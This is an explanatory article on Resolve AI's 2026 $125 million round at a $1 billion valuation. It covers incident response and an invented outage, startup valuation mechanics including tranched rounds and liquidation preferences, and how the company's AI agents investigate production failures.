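# Resolve AI's $125 million funding round at a $1 billion valuation

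## What it takes to keep software running

Resolve AI, a San Francisco company founded in early 2024, sells AI agents that investigate and repair failures in live software. In February 2026 it closed a $125 million funding round at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resolve AI raises $125M at $1B valuation to automate application maintenance* (2026). Its agents do part of the work of site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping live systems available and restoring them after failures. Vendors sell such agents as "AI SRE", and their value to a buyer depends a good deal on which steps take the most time when something breaks.

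### Production and the changes that break it

Engineers use "production" to mean the live systems that serve a company's users, as opposed to the test systems where they try things out first. Most large applications consist of services, which are separate programs that each do one job and call one another over a network, often with a different team responsible for each. For example, a payment on a website can depend on identity checks, inventory, databases and an outside payment processor (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Traversal raises 120 million for AI site reliability engineering*, 2026). The Chinese video platform Kuaishou runs more than 200,000 services. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case there in which a single storage service crashed. Connections to it timed out, and the failures spread up through three layers of dependent services, each with dozens of other possible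 causes, before an alert finally went off for a recommendation service.

For example, a small hypothetical shop might have a checkout service that takes orders, a subscriptions service that renews memberships and a refunds service that sends money back. All three call a fourth service, payments, which keeps its records in a database. If payments slows down, the other three slow down too, even though nobody has changed them.

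Teams change software in production all the time. A release replaces a service's code with a new version, while a configuration change alters a setting, such as a time limit, without touching the code. Either can cause an outage. Google sorted thousands of its outage reports from 2010 to 2017 by trigger, and its *Results of Postmortem Analysis* attributes 37% to new code, 31% to configuration changes and 2% to hardware. At another large cloud service, Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found that code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of high-severity incidents, as cited in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026). That count puts faulty deployments in a separate category, so its lower figure doesn't contradict Google's. Repairs also suggest that configuration is a common source of trouble. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) reports that at Wikimedia, changes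 that followed an incident were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to touch server configuration.

When software fails, an experienced engineer asks early on what changed. With many teams at work, there are many changes to check, and vendors argue that AI-written code is adding more.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers build services to emit data about themselves while they run. This data is telemetry, and observability is the practice of collecting and reading it, along with the tools for doing so. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* distinguishes three kinds. A log is a timestamped message from a service:

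```
14:00:31  ERROR  checkout  request 7f3a: no answer from payments after 5000 ms
```

A metric is a number aggregated over a period, here the percentage of checkout's calls to payments that failed in one minute:

```
checkout.payment_calls.failed_percent   14:02   44
```

A trace follows one request through the services it reaches and times each step:

```
request 7f3a:  checkout 5.00 s  >  payments 4.99 s  >  (no database query)
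```

A healthy request in the same shop takes 0.3 seconds, half of it in a database query.

Each kind of data leaves something out. The metric shows the size of the problem and the minute it began, but not how it happened. The log identifies a service that failed to answer, but that service may have been waiting for another. The trace comes closest to an explanation, but companies often store traces for only a sample of requests. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists this sampling among the reasons why the evidence in an incident is so often incomplete.

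OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software produces and exports this data, and leaves storage and display to other tools. It began in 2019 as a merger of two overlapping projects. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts it, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026). A company that uses the standard can switch analysis tools without rewriting the code that takes the measurements, which helps new vendors. Michele Mancioppi of the observability vendor Dash0 says in the announcement that vendors used to compete on who had the best telemetry, and now compete on what they do with the telemetry everybody has.

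### From alert to repair

An alert is an automatic notice that a measurement has crossed a set limit. An urgent alert, called a page, rings someone's phone. Engineers take turns being on call, which means answering pages at any hour, and Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns that each page takes up valuable time. When pages come too often, people skim them and miss the real one. Google therefore advises teams to spend far more effort on alerts for symptoms, the things users notice, than on alerts for causes. The advice is sound, but an engineer paged about a symptom still has to find its cause.

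An incident is a failure or slowdown in production that needs a response. One fault can set off many alerts. When Google's cloud failed in June 2025, the on-call engineer at GitLab, a customer, received more than 17 pages within minutes, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) divides the usual response into four stages: detection, triage (judging severity and finding the right team), diagnosis and mitigation.

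Diagnosis ends when someone identifies the root cause, the change or fault that set off the incident, as distinct from its symptoms. Definitions vary. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on, while Google allows an incident to have several root causes, such as a poorly tested script. Remediation is the action that ends the incident, often just undoing the last change.

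### The payment incident, minute by minute

The payments service in the invented shop keeps a connection pool, a set of 50 open database connections that its requests share. Grab's *Deep Dive into Database Timeouts in Rails* explains that a pool limits the load on the database and saves each request the time it takes to open a connection. In the early afternoon, the payments service receives 120 requests a second, and each uses a connection for 0.15 seconds, so on average 120 × 0.15 = 18 connections are in use.

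At 14:00 an engineer tidying up settings files replaces the 50 with the company's default of 10. Ten connections can serve 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67, requests a second. The other 53, or 44% of all requests, wait in line until the calling service gives up after five seconds. The requests that succeed are slow.

At 14:04, alerts fire in checkout, subscriptions and refunds. The payments service raises no alert because its alert counts errors, and the service drops requests from disconnected callers without recording an error. The on-call engineer's phone rings, and by 14:10 she is at her laptop.

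She starts with checkout, which has the most failures and had a release at 13:40. She reads through that release until 14:22, then notices that subscriptions and refunds are failing too, though neither had a release. All three services started failing at exactly 14:00, so she stops suspecting the checkout release. Their logs show calls to payments timing out, so she pages the payments team, and a colleague joins at 14:28.

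Together they open the trace of a failed request and see that it spent five seconds inside payments without reaching the database. They check whether the database is overloaded, and by 14:33 its metrics show that it is nearly idle but that its open connections fell from 50 to 10 at 14:00. They go through the day's configuration changes and find the edited line at 14:40.

A second engineer reviews the correction, and the rollout starts at 14:46. By 14:52 every copy of payments has restarted with 50 connections. The failures stop, but subscriptions still has a backlog of renewals. At 15:00 the backlog is gone, the metrics have held steady, and the engineer closes the incident. Responders in *Failures and Fixes* (2020) also checked that the indicators behind the original alert had returned to normal.

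Incidents of this type are fairly common. In March 2026, a pooling setting left over from an older architecture exhausted Tracktile's database connections during a routine deployment. The company's *Root Cause Analysis — Service Degradation, March 3, 2026* (2026) reports about an hour and 45 minutes of degraded service. Gadget's *Database Configuration Change and Service Disruption* (2024) describes about 45 minutes of disruption during maintenance meant to relieve pressure on a connection pool.

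### How much of an outage a faster diagnosis saves

Two measures matter here. Time to root cause runs from the start of the investigation to the naming of the root cause, which in the shop took 30 minutes. Mean time to resolution (MTTR) is the average, over many incidents, of the time from the start or detection of the incident to restored service. Suppose a tool had cut the diagnosis by 90%, to three minutes:

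| Phase | Clock time | Minutes | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14:00–14:04 | 4 | 4 |
| Engineer gets to her laptop | 14:04–14:10 | 6 | 6 |
| Diagnosis | 14:10–14:40 | 30 | 3 |
| Undoing the change | 14:40–14:52 | 12 | 12 |
| Recovery and checks | 14:52–15:00 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 60 | 33 |

The outage shrinks by 45%. If diagnosis takes up a share *s* of the outage and a tool cuts diagnosis time by a fraction *r*, the outage gets shorter by *s* × *r*, here 0.5 × 0.9. Even with instant diagnosis, the outage would last half an hour. A tool that starts on its own at 14:04 could have the diagnosis ready when the engineer sits down at 14:10, but the repair can't start until she arrives unless the company lets the tool make it.

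The share *s* varies widely. Clerk, which sells log-in software, had intermittent failures for 62 hours in September 2025, and diagnosis took nearly all of that time. Clerk's *Postmortem* (2025) explains that an automatic database upgrade had made new connections much faster to open. Clerk's servers replaced their connections every 15 minutes, and after the upgrade they gradually began doing so at the same time. The metrics were sampled only once a minute, which hid the pattern. The team first suspected an attack with fraudulent sign-ups, which was causing its own surges about every ten minutes. They also froze releases as a precaution, which made matters worse because each deployment would have staggered the connections again. Once they understood the problem, one configuration change fixed it immediately.

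In Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025, the repair took longer than the diagnosis. Engineers found the root cause within 10 minutes, according to Google's report, which the ticketing-software company Ventrata reproduced on its status page. They took about 40 minutes to bypass the faulty code everywhere, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, and smaller regions began to recover only then. A diagnosis ten times as fast would have saved nine minutes at most. GitLab's alerts began at 18:06 UTC, and its service did not fully recover until 20:46. GitLab could not have shortened that time by diagnosing the problem faster on its side.

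Repairs differ as much as diagnoses do. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined several thousand incidents at Meta and found that the median time to mitigation varied more than tenfold by type of cause. Some incidents ended when a change was undone, while others required repairing data or retraining a model.

Vendors' percentages call for some care. At Kuaishou, the average time to find a root cause fell 77%, from about 52 minutes to 11.8, after the company introduced an AI system. The two averages cover different periods and different failures, so the system may not account for the whole drop. Even if it does, the outage would be about 40 minutes shorter, not 77% shorter, because finding the cause is only part of an outage. Definitions of MTTR also vary. The shop's outage lasts 56 minutes if counted from detection instead of from the start. Tian and colleagues use MTTR for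 a median that covers only the faults an agent repaired, so an agent that fixed only easy faults would look fast. MTTR is normally a mean, so one incident like Clerk's affects it as much as sixty like the shop's.

### Runbooks, alarm grouping and agents

Engineers automated parts of this work long before language models. The oldest tool is the runbook, or playbook, a set of steps for a known problem. Teams can turn it into a script, but it helps even on paper. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* reports that Google saw a threefold improvement in MTTR over improvisation. But a runbook covers only what its writers foresaw. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it cannot choose a new query when the evidence contradicts the expected path. In the shop, a script for payment timeouts would probably have restarted payments, and the restarted copies would have loaded the same file, still containing the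 10.

Statistical tools group alarms that arrive together from connected services and rank components by how abnormal they look. Grouping would have combined the shop's three alarms into one incident and might have saved the engineer from investigating checkout unnecessarily. Ranking by errors would have sent her straight to checkout, since payments recorded none. Google wrote that its teams avoid "magic" systems that try to detect causality automatically, and that few of them maintain elaborate rules about service dependencies, because the infrastructure keeps changing. Other tools search for similar past incidents, which suggests a possible cause of the current one but provides no evidence for it.

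An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a log search and choosing its next step from the result. According to Zhao and colleagues, this choice separates agents from earlier fixed pipelines more than any fluency with language does. In the shop, an agent could go from the timeouts to the trace, then to the connection count and the list of changes, without waiting for a colleague to join. It could also confidently blame the 13:40 release of checkout, as the engineer did at first. The team would then undo a harmless release while 44% of payments kept failing.

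## The terms of the round and what the $1 billion means

Spiros Xanthos and Mayank Agarwal started Resolve AI to build such agents after spending much of their careers working on the telemetry the agents read. Their investors rely heavily on that record to explain the price they paid.

### The founders' record

Xanthos grew up in Greece and went to the University of Illinois for a doctorate in computer science. A summer internship at Google in 2005 led to a job offer, according to *How Resolve AI is Building Agents to Keep the World's Software Running* (Durkosh, 2025), an article on the venture capital firm Greylock's website. He turned the offer down, left the doctorate and founded Pattern Insight with his adviser and two other students. Its software searched large volumes of log data, and its customers included Cisco and Qualcomm.

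In 2012 VMware, a maker of software for data centres, bought Log Insight, a Pattern Insight product, along with its technology and team, as Xanthos told customers in *Log Insight has been Acquired by VMware* (2012). Durkosh writes that VMware acquired Pattern Insight itself, but the company kept its business in analysing source code, according to the University of Illinois Research Park's *Enterpriseworks graduate, Pattern Insight, technology acquired by VMware*. Neither side disclosed the terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *VMware Buys Log Insight to Analyze the Cloud* (2012).

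After two and a half years at VMware, Xanthos started Ezhome, a home-maintenance service that the funding announcements don't mention. He and Agarwal then founded Omnition, which built tools for tracing requests through many services. Splunk, a large seller of log-analysis software, agreed to buy Omnition in September 2019, before it had launched publicly. Splunk said it was gaining more than a dozen engineers. It did not disclose the price, according to Dark Reading's *Splunk Buys Microservices Monitoring Firm Omnition* (2019). The "two prior exits" in Resolve AI's announcements therefore show that large companies twice wanted what Xanthos had built, but they don't show how well the earlier investors did.

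Xanthos ran an observability business of more than 400 people at Splunk, with Agarwal as chief architect. The idea for Resolve AI came from their experience there. Splunk had made six acquisitions in two and a half years, and the combined systems kept failing. Xanthos writes in *Introducing Resolve AI* that 90% of the SRE team resigned in six months, worn out by on-call duty.

Resolve AI and Greylock also credit the founders with co-creating OpenTelemetry, which is generous. *A Brief History of OpenTelemetry (So Far)* (Sigelman and McLean, 2019) lists Google, LightStep, Microsoft and Uber as the companies represented on the project's first governance and technical committees, but not Omnition. Omnition did contribute, since Google (2019) counted it among five companies making major investments in OpenCensus, one of the two projects that merged into OpenTelemetry. Durkosh's wording, that Xanthos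 "helped create and grow" the project, fits the record better.

### Three financings

Resolve AI came out of stealth in October 2024 and announced a $35 million seed round. Greylock led the round, joined by Unusual Ventures and individual investors such as Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. It was Greylock's largest investment of the year to that point, according to Reuters' *Greylock-backed Resolve AI raises 35 million dollars in seed funding*. The company was less than a year old and had a handful of customers, including the database company DataStax. Neither Xanthos nor Greylock's *Introducing Resolve* gave a valuation.

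The Series A followed on 4 February 2026, when Resolve AI announced that it had raised $125 million at a $1 billion valuation (Resolve AI, 2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and existing investors Greylock, Unusual Ventures, Artisanal Ventures and A* bought more shares. The company planned to use the money to develop its product, expand its engineering and sales teams, and support new enterprise customers. SiliconANGLE reported that the money would also fund custom AI models.

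*Building the AI for Production* (2026) explains why Lightspeed led the round. Lightspeed argues that AI coding tools are producing software faster than engineers can look after it, and that the established observability vendors built their products to collect and display data, not to reason about failures. It also expects the product to expand from handling incidents to cutting cloud costs and helping engineers write code. The team also impressed Lightspeed, which counted 14 former DeepMind engineers and found 40 people at work on a Sunday visit. Lightspeed writes that engineers already spent roughly 70% of their time keeping production running, while Greylock's figure for a similar list of chores was up to 90%. Neither firm gives a source.

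On 16 April 2026 Resolve AI (2026) announced a further $40 million, which it called an extension of the Series A, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The investment firm DST Global co-led the round with Salesforce Ventures, whose parent company is also a customer. The money was for the platform, sales and long-term research, including a new unit, Resolve AI Labs. When Resolve AI (2026) appointed a president in August, it still described the April round as its latest.

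| Date | Round | Amount | Announced valuation | Sum of rounds so far | Company's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Seed | $35M | none | $35M | $35M |
| 4 February 2026 | Series A | $125M | $1B | $160M | "more than $150M" |
| 16 April 2026 | Extension | $40M | $1.5B | $200M | "more than $190 million" |

The company's totals are about $10 million below the sum of its rounds. Unusual Ventures' *Resolve AI Raises $125M Series A to Build "AI for Prod"* (2026) gives $160 million for February, which matches the sum. Perhaps the company rounded each amount up slightly, so the true totals are just under $160 million and $200 million, and it described them as "more than" $150 million and $190 million to be safe. The difference doesn't affect the valuation.

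### What $125 million buys

In a priced round, a startup creates new shares and sells them at a fixed price. Investors normally receive preferred shares, which carry extra rights, while founders and employees hold common shares or options to buy them. The pre-money valuation is the share price times the number of shares before the round. The post-money valuation is the same price times the number of shares after the round, so it is higher by the amount invested. Both share counts are normally "fully diluted", meaning they include employees' options and treat every preferred share as if its owner had converted it to common stock.

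Resolve AI did not say whether the $1 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was post-money, it included the $125 million raised, and the investors bought 12.5% of the company (125 ÷ 1,000). If it was pre-money, the company was worth $1.125 billion with the new cash, and they bought 11.1% (125 ÷ 1,125). If the company had 100 million shares before the round, the investors would have paid $8.75 a share in the first case and $10 in the second.

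The $1 billion is more likely a post-money valuation than a pre-money one. Venture investors traditionally quote the post-money figure, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) used the term explicitly for another Series A that Lightspeed led, the $300 million round for the chip-design lab Ricursive Intelligence announced in January. The calculations below assume post-money.

The 12.5% belongs to all the buyers together. Resolve AI has not announced how they divided it, but it did say that the four existing investors each put in more than their pro rata. A pro rata right lets an investor buy enough of a new round to keep the same percentage of the company. For example, if an investor holds 10 million of the 100 million shares and buys none of the 14.3 million new ones at $8.75, her stake shrinks from 10% to 8.75%. If she buys a tenth of the new shares, for $12.5 million, she stays at 10%,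 and if she buys more, her stake grows.

When every existing investor in a round increases its stake and a new investor joins, only the founders, employees and any seed investors who did not take part are diluted. Buying by existing investors is a good sign, since they have seen the accounts. It is weaker evidence that the price was right, because a high price also raises the paper value of the shares they already own.

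### Why the company called the round "non-blended"

The word "non-blended" in the February announcement refers to a practice that spread among AI startups in 2025, in which a company sells one round in two parts, or tranches, at different prices and announces only the higher valuation. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a lawyer who works on such deals, describes the usual sequence, in which a lead investor buys at, say, a $200 million valuation and other investors buy at $500 million three to eight weeks later.

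Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced raising $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. Two people familiar with the deal told Newcomer that the venture firm Benchmark had bought the first tranche alone, at a $250 million valuation. The second tranche closed days later at more than four times that valuation.

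An invented company with 100 million existing shares shows what this does to the numbers. In both columns it raises $125 million and announces a $1 billion valuation:

| | One price | Two prices |
|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $125M at $8.75 | $100M at $6.00 |
| Second purchase | none | $25M at $8.36 |
| New shares | 14.3M | 19.7M |
| Investors' stake | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Headline valuation | $1B | $1B |
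| Average price paid | $8.75 | $6.36 |
| Blended valuation | $1B | $761M |

After the first purchase, the company has 116.7 million shares. For another $25 million to bring the total to $1 billion, those shares must be worth $975 million, or $8.36 each. The headline valuation applies that price to every share, although four-fifths of the money came in at $6 a share. The blended valuation uses the average price instead, which gives about $761 million. Dividing the $125 million raised by the 16.4% stake it bought gives the same result.

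Selling the cheaper shares leaves the existing owners with almost four percentage points less of the company. In return they get a famous investor and a headline that attracts recruits and customers. Foley & Lardner's lawyer thinks a step up in price is defensible when something material happened between the two purchases, such as a large new contract. Recruits are the most likely to be misled, since they may value a grant of 100,000 shares at $836,000 when investors spent most of their money on shares at $6.

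Estimates of how common the practice is differ widely. One investor told Newcomer that about 25% of the deals he had seen in recent months had two valuations, and six others agreed that the practice had become pervasive. Foley & Lardner cites only 20 such deals over six to twelve months in data from Carta, whose software many startups use to track their shares. The investors were probably describing the most sought-after AI companies, where a well-known firm can demand a discount. Carta can also hardly count a deal whose two halves look like separate rounds.

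Resolve AI called the $1 billion valuation "non-blended," apparently to address whether some investors had bought a first tranche at a lower price. That question was bound to come up for an AI round at this valuation in early 2026. The term most naturally means that every investor in the round paid the same price, so the headline and blended valuations are equal. The company did not give a share price that would let outsiders check this.

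The company counts the April extension as part of the Series A, so the Series A as a whole sold at two prices. Suppose again that there were 100 million shares before February and that the company issued no others between the two sales. The February buyers then paid $8.75 a share and the April buyers about $12.78. The average was $9.47, which gives a blended valuation of about $1.11 billion for the full $165 million. Resolve AI announced both valuations openly, ten weeks apart, but describing the round only as "a Series A at $1.5 billion" leaves out that three-quarters of the money came in at $1 billion.

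### Why the shares are not all worth the same

Even if a round has a single price, the $1 billion figure is problematic because it values every share at what the new investors paid. They bought preferred shares, and most of the other shares are probably common stock.

The most important extra right is usually the liquidation preference. It entitles investors to get a set amount back, typically what they put in, before common shareholders receive anything from a sale or a closure. Investors can give up the preference and convert to common shares when that pays better. For an investment *I* at a post-money valuation *P*, a sale at price *X* brings the investors the larger of two amounts:

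- their percentage of the sale, (*I* ÷ *P*) × *X*
- their money back, or all of *X* if the sale brings in less than *I*

If investors put in $125 million at a $1 billion valuation on these ordinary terms, and there are no other preferred shares, they own 12.5% of the company. If a buyer pays $2 billion, the investors convert to common shares and collect 12.5%, or $250 million. If a buyer pays $400 million, 12.5% would be only $50 million, so they take back their $125 million instead and leave $275 million for everyone else. If a buyer pays $100 million, they take all of it. A preferred share therefore pays the same as a common share in a sale above $1 billion and more in a sale below it. This makes it worth more than a common share on the day of the round, so applying its price to every share overstates the company's value.

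Resolve AI has not announced the terms of its investors' liquidation preferences. If all of them have the standard right to get their money back before other shareholders are paid, their combined claim has been about $200 million since April, and a sale at that price would leave the founders and employees with nothing.

Finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev worked out how much difference this makes for unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They identified 156 American unicorns and obtained usable contracts for 135. The contracts came from certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that define the rights of each class of shares. Lawyers and law students coded the terms by hand because commercial databases left out some of the most valuable ones.

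Their method works backwards from the price of the latest round. They assume that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares, including all the rights attached. They then simulate what the company might sell or go public for, assuming an average wait of four years and very large swings in value, and calculate what each class of shares would receive in each case. The fair value of the company is the starting value at which the new investors' expected payout, discounted to the present, equals what they paid.

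*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) found that the post-money valuations of 135 companies averaged 48% above fair value. Fourteen of the valuations were more than double fair value, and 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion at fair value. The latest round's price overvalued common shares, the kind that employees hold, by 56%, because they were worth less than the newest preferred shares.

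The payments company Square is the best-known case. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each, for a post-money valuation of $6 billion. It guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 a share in a public offering and ranked them ahead of all other shareholders. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. Square went public in November 2015 at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the money raised in the offering. Because of the guarantee, the 2014 buyers received $93 million worth of extra shares.

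Their simplest example happens to resemble Resolve AI's round. An invented unicorn raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation, on ordinary terms, after one earlier round of $50 million. The model gives a fair value of $771 million, so the headline overstates it by 30%. Roughly a quarter of that gap has nothing to do with preferences. It arises because the share count includes options that the company has set aside for future employees and not yet granted, and without them the overstatement drops to 23%. The special terms push it the other way:

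| Terms of the newest shares | Headline above fair value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | 30% |
| Paid before all other investors | 36% |
| Money back in a public offering | 56% |
| Twice the money back in a sale | 94% |

If Resolve AI's February round had ordinary terms, the company's value would probably be near the same $771 million. This estimate is rough because the actual contracts may differ and the study only covers rounds up to early 2017.

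The model's "fair" value assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares, and uses that price to estimate what the other shares are worth. If Lightspeed paid too much or too little, the model's value for Resolve AI would be too high or too low. Venture capitalists are aware of the gap between headline prices and fair value. In a survey that the 2017 paper cites, 91% of them said they thought unicorns were overvalued. The investors who pay these prices know what rights they are getting, but an employee with stock options may not know about those rights.

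### The $500 million rise

Ten weeks after the Series A, the valuation had risen by half. SiliconANGLE's *Resolve AI raises $40M at $1.5B valuation to optimize production environments* (2026) described this as a $500 million increase in under three months. If both figures are post-money, $40 million of the increase is the new cash. The other $460 million comes from valuing the existing shares, which nobody bought, at a higher price.

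The April investors paid $40 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, which bought them about 2.7% of the company. The valuation applied their price to the other 97.3% as well. Stock markets also value public companies from small trades, but many buyers and sellers keep correcting the price. In April, a few investors agreed on a price once with a company that was free to choose the most enthusiastic bidder. At that price, the February buyers' $125 million stake was worth about $182 million on paper, but they might not have found buyers for all their shares.

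In Gornall and Strebulaev's model, the headline valuation also overstates fair value more when the purchase is small. In their example, a $400 million investment at a $1 billion valuation produces an overstatement of only 14%, while a $10 million investment produces 44%. An investor with a small claim is very likely to get all of it back, so the protection is worth more per share. The April purchase, at 2.7% of the company, falls between their 1% and 10% examples, which on ordinary terms would suggest an overstatement of 30% to 44% and a fair value between about $1.04 billion and $1.15 billion. The rise since February would then be roughly $270 million to $380 million. Resolve AI has more earlier preferred shares, which would probably narrow the gap between the headline valuation and fair value somewhat.

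Better terms for investors can raise a company's headline valuation even when the company is worth no more than before. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares at a post-money valuation 36% above that of its previous round and promised the buyers twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev calculate that its fair value had dropped by 67%. In their model, a company with a $1.5 billion headline valuation and a promise of that kind has a fair value of about $773 million, practically the same as one with a $1 billion headline valuation on ordinary terms. There is no sign that Resolve AI promised anything similar, and only 8 of the 135 unicorns had given their newest investors more than their money back in a sale. But Resolve AI's two valuations are comparable only if the terms were alike, and the company has not announced the terms of either round.

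The announcements don't clearly show what changed between February and April. The April announcement introduced a new research unit and its chief scientist but named no new customers. Its customer list was the same as February's except that it left out the database company MongoDB, which may mean little. The investors may have seen unpublished sales figures. In August the company reported that new business had grown strongly in the second quarter, which began two weeks before the extension. Salesforce could also judge the product from its own experience, though a customer may have reasons to invest in a supplier beyond the return on its shares.

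## How Resolve AI investigates a failure

Resolve AI's system, used by Salesforce and other customers, has three main parts: connections to the tools a customer already runs, a map of the customer's services, and a group of agents that use both to look for root causes. The technical documentation covers the connections in enough detail for a customer to check them. Public information about the agents comes mostly from the company's blog posts and interviews with Xanthos, which describe how the agents should work but offer few ways to confirm that they do.

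### Connecting to a customer's systems

The agents need the same tools an on-call engineer uses. Resolve AI's *Setup and integrations* describes how a customer sets up log-ins, then connects its infrastructure, observability tools, code and finally Slack, where engineers discuss incidents. By May 2026 the company offered more than 60 ready-made connections, according to its launch post for that month's release.

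Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, which spreads copies of each service over a cluster of machines. For these customers, Resolve AI supplies the Satellite, a small program that runs inside the cluster. According to Resolve AI's *Resolve Satellite*, the program has read-only access to Kubernetes' records of services, settings and recent events. It also passes the agents' queries to monitoring tools behind the company's firewall and returns the results over an encrypted connection. Passwords stay inside the customer's network, and the customer can mask sensitive fields before the results leave. If the customer turns on logging, the Satellite also records every request it makes to these tools, so the customer can see what the agents looked at. The customer also has to list the addresses the Satellite may contact, because an empty list allows all of them.

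Resolve AI does not keep its own copy of a customer's telemetry. The company's *Why root cause lives between your tools and systems* gives two reasons: a copy always lags behind the live system, and storing one would give Resolve AI the costs and obligations of a telemetry provider. However, the agents can find only what the customer's tools have kept. If a customer stores traces for one request in a hundred, the agents have no traces for the other 99.

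Choosing where to search is harder than connecting to the tools, according to the same post. Grafana, a popular dashboard tool, draws on several databases for metrics and traces, and a Splunk installation can divide its logs among many indexes. An agent that searches the wrong index may find nothing and could easily mistake that for proof that nothing went wrong.

### The map of services

The company calls its map a knowledge graph. It consists of nodes, which are things such as services and databases, and edges, which are the relationships between them. The graph of the invented shop would include these edges:

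```
checkout        calls             payments
subscriptions   calls             payments
refunds         calls             payments
payments        keeps records in  payments database
```

Three failing services all depend on payments, so it is a good place to look even though it raised no alert. Manoj Acharya, an engineering executive at Grafana Labs, similarly argues in the company's *The rise of agentic AI in production* (2026) that if many services call one database and that database is in trouble, it is probably the root cause.

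Real graphs are far larger. In *Empowering Agentic AI with Knowledge Graphs*, Steven Karis, Resolve AI's chief architect, puts a big company's graph at more than 50,000 nodes and 500,000 edges. His team wrote a query language, Gragg, so that agents could search graphs of this size safely. The edges also run from services to the machines and storage they depend on. In one example from Resolve AI, agents follow these edges from failing services to memory errors in a single server.

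Resolve AI infers many of the edges between services from address lookups. Before the checkout service calls the payments service, it looks up the address on a DNS server, which works like a phone book. According to Resolve AI's *DNS Tap*, the DNS server forwards a record of each lookup to the Satellite, which registers a dependency between the two services. This method requires no changes to the services' code, so it suits companies that trace only some of their requests.

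But a lookup is weak evidence of a dependency, because checkout can look up the address of payments without needing payments to function. A service with a fixed numeric address in its settings makes no lookup at all. Two services that communicate through a message queue look up the queue, not each other. Old edges are also hard to remove, since a service that has stopped making lookups may have kept its connection open. Resolve AI combines the lookups with Kubernetes records and traces, which can fill some of these gaps, though many users of this method don't have traces.

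The Satellite rereads the Kubernetes records every five or ten minutes by default (the documentation gives both figures), so the map may not yet show the sort of recent change that causes many incidents. Xanthos told Grafana Labs that the map doesn't have to be perfect, because agents can also work out connections as they investigate. That is reasonable as long as they do so whenever the map is wrong, but they can't tell from the map alone when it is.

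### What the system remembers

The system keeps a separate memory for facts that the map doesn't include, such as that payments normally answers in 0.3 seconds, or that one of its alerts goes off every Monday for no good reason. The memory also records who owns each service and how to write a useful log query for it. Resolve AI's *How the agent learns and improves over time* describes two sources for this memory. Before the first alert, the system explores the connected tools and drafts a set of facts for the customer to correct. After that, engineers add to the memory by rating an investigation, explaining what it got wrong, or correcting the agent in Slack.

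Li, Anderson and colleagues point out in *SDO agents that remember* that an agent which starts each session from scratch must rediscover the same root cause every time a failure recurs. Resolve AI's agents now share what they learn through a common memory called Hivemind, and engineers can correct anything in it, according to the company's *Superhuman SREs for all your reliability work*.

Memory can also mislead an agent. If an overloaded database caused last month's payment timeouts, an agent that recalls this will probably check the database first, even if today's timeouts have a different cause. Noah Schlager, the Resolve AI engineer who explains the memory system, warns that language models readily produce plausible knowledge that makes an agent worse without anyone noticing. The company therefore tests changes to the memory on the same practice cases it uses for the agents. The approach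 is sound, but the company has reported no figures for how much of the memory is wrong.

### From an alert to competing hypotheses

The work normally starts with an alert. An agent first triages it, deciding whether to silence it, take an action the customer has defined in advance, send it to the right team or investigate further. The security company Zscaler receives more than 150,000 alerts a month, or about one every 17 seconds, so its engineers could not look into each one properly. Resolve AI (2026) announced on 21 May that its agents were now the first responders for every on-call alert, typically finishing triage within five minutes, but its launch post of the same day describes the new triage mode as still in early access.

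For a harder case, the system starts a group of agents. Karis says that investigators each pursue one hypothesis, verifiers check their conclusions, and communicators keep the rest of the company informed. Resolve AI's product page, *AI SRE*, also shows a Lead, a Triager and a Mitigator. The Lead is presumably the planner that draws up the hypotheses and assigns them, but the company has explained little about how it chooses them. This is a serious gap, because the investigators can't confirm a cause that isn't among the hypotheses.

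The shop's incident shows what the group has to do. This run is as invented as the shop, but it follows the steps the company describes. At 14:04, three alerts arrive from checkout, subscriptions and refunds. The map leads from all three to payments, and the list of recent changes includes the 13:40 release of checkout. The planner hands out three hypotheses, and the investigators test them at the same time:

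| Hypothesis | What the investigator queries | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13:40 release broke checkout | Checkout's failures since 13:40; releases of the other two services | No failures until 14:00; the other two fail from the same minute and had no release | Rejected |
| The payments database is overloaded | The database's load; the trace of a failed request | The database is nearly idle, and the request never reached it | Rejected |
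| Payments has too few database connections | Open connections; changes to payments' settings | Connections fell from 50 to 10 at 14:00, when an engineer edited the setting | Supported |

The on-call engineer spent 12 minutes on the first hypothesis. The 20-minute gap between the release and the failures would not have been enough to reject it, because some releases cause failures only after a delay.

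Xanthos told Grafana Labs about a failure in Resolve AI's own systems that took days to appear. Someone added a function that locked database records in no fixed order. It caused no problems until a burst of events a few days later, when many copies of the program tried to lock the same records and blocked one another. Engineers had edited the code several times in between, but the agents traced the problem to the original change. If they had looked only at the latest change, they would have blamed the wrong one. This is a good example of what the system can do, but the company picked it.

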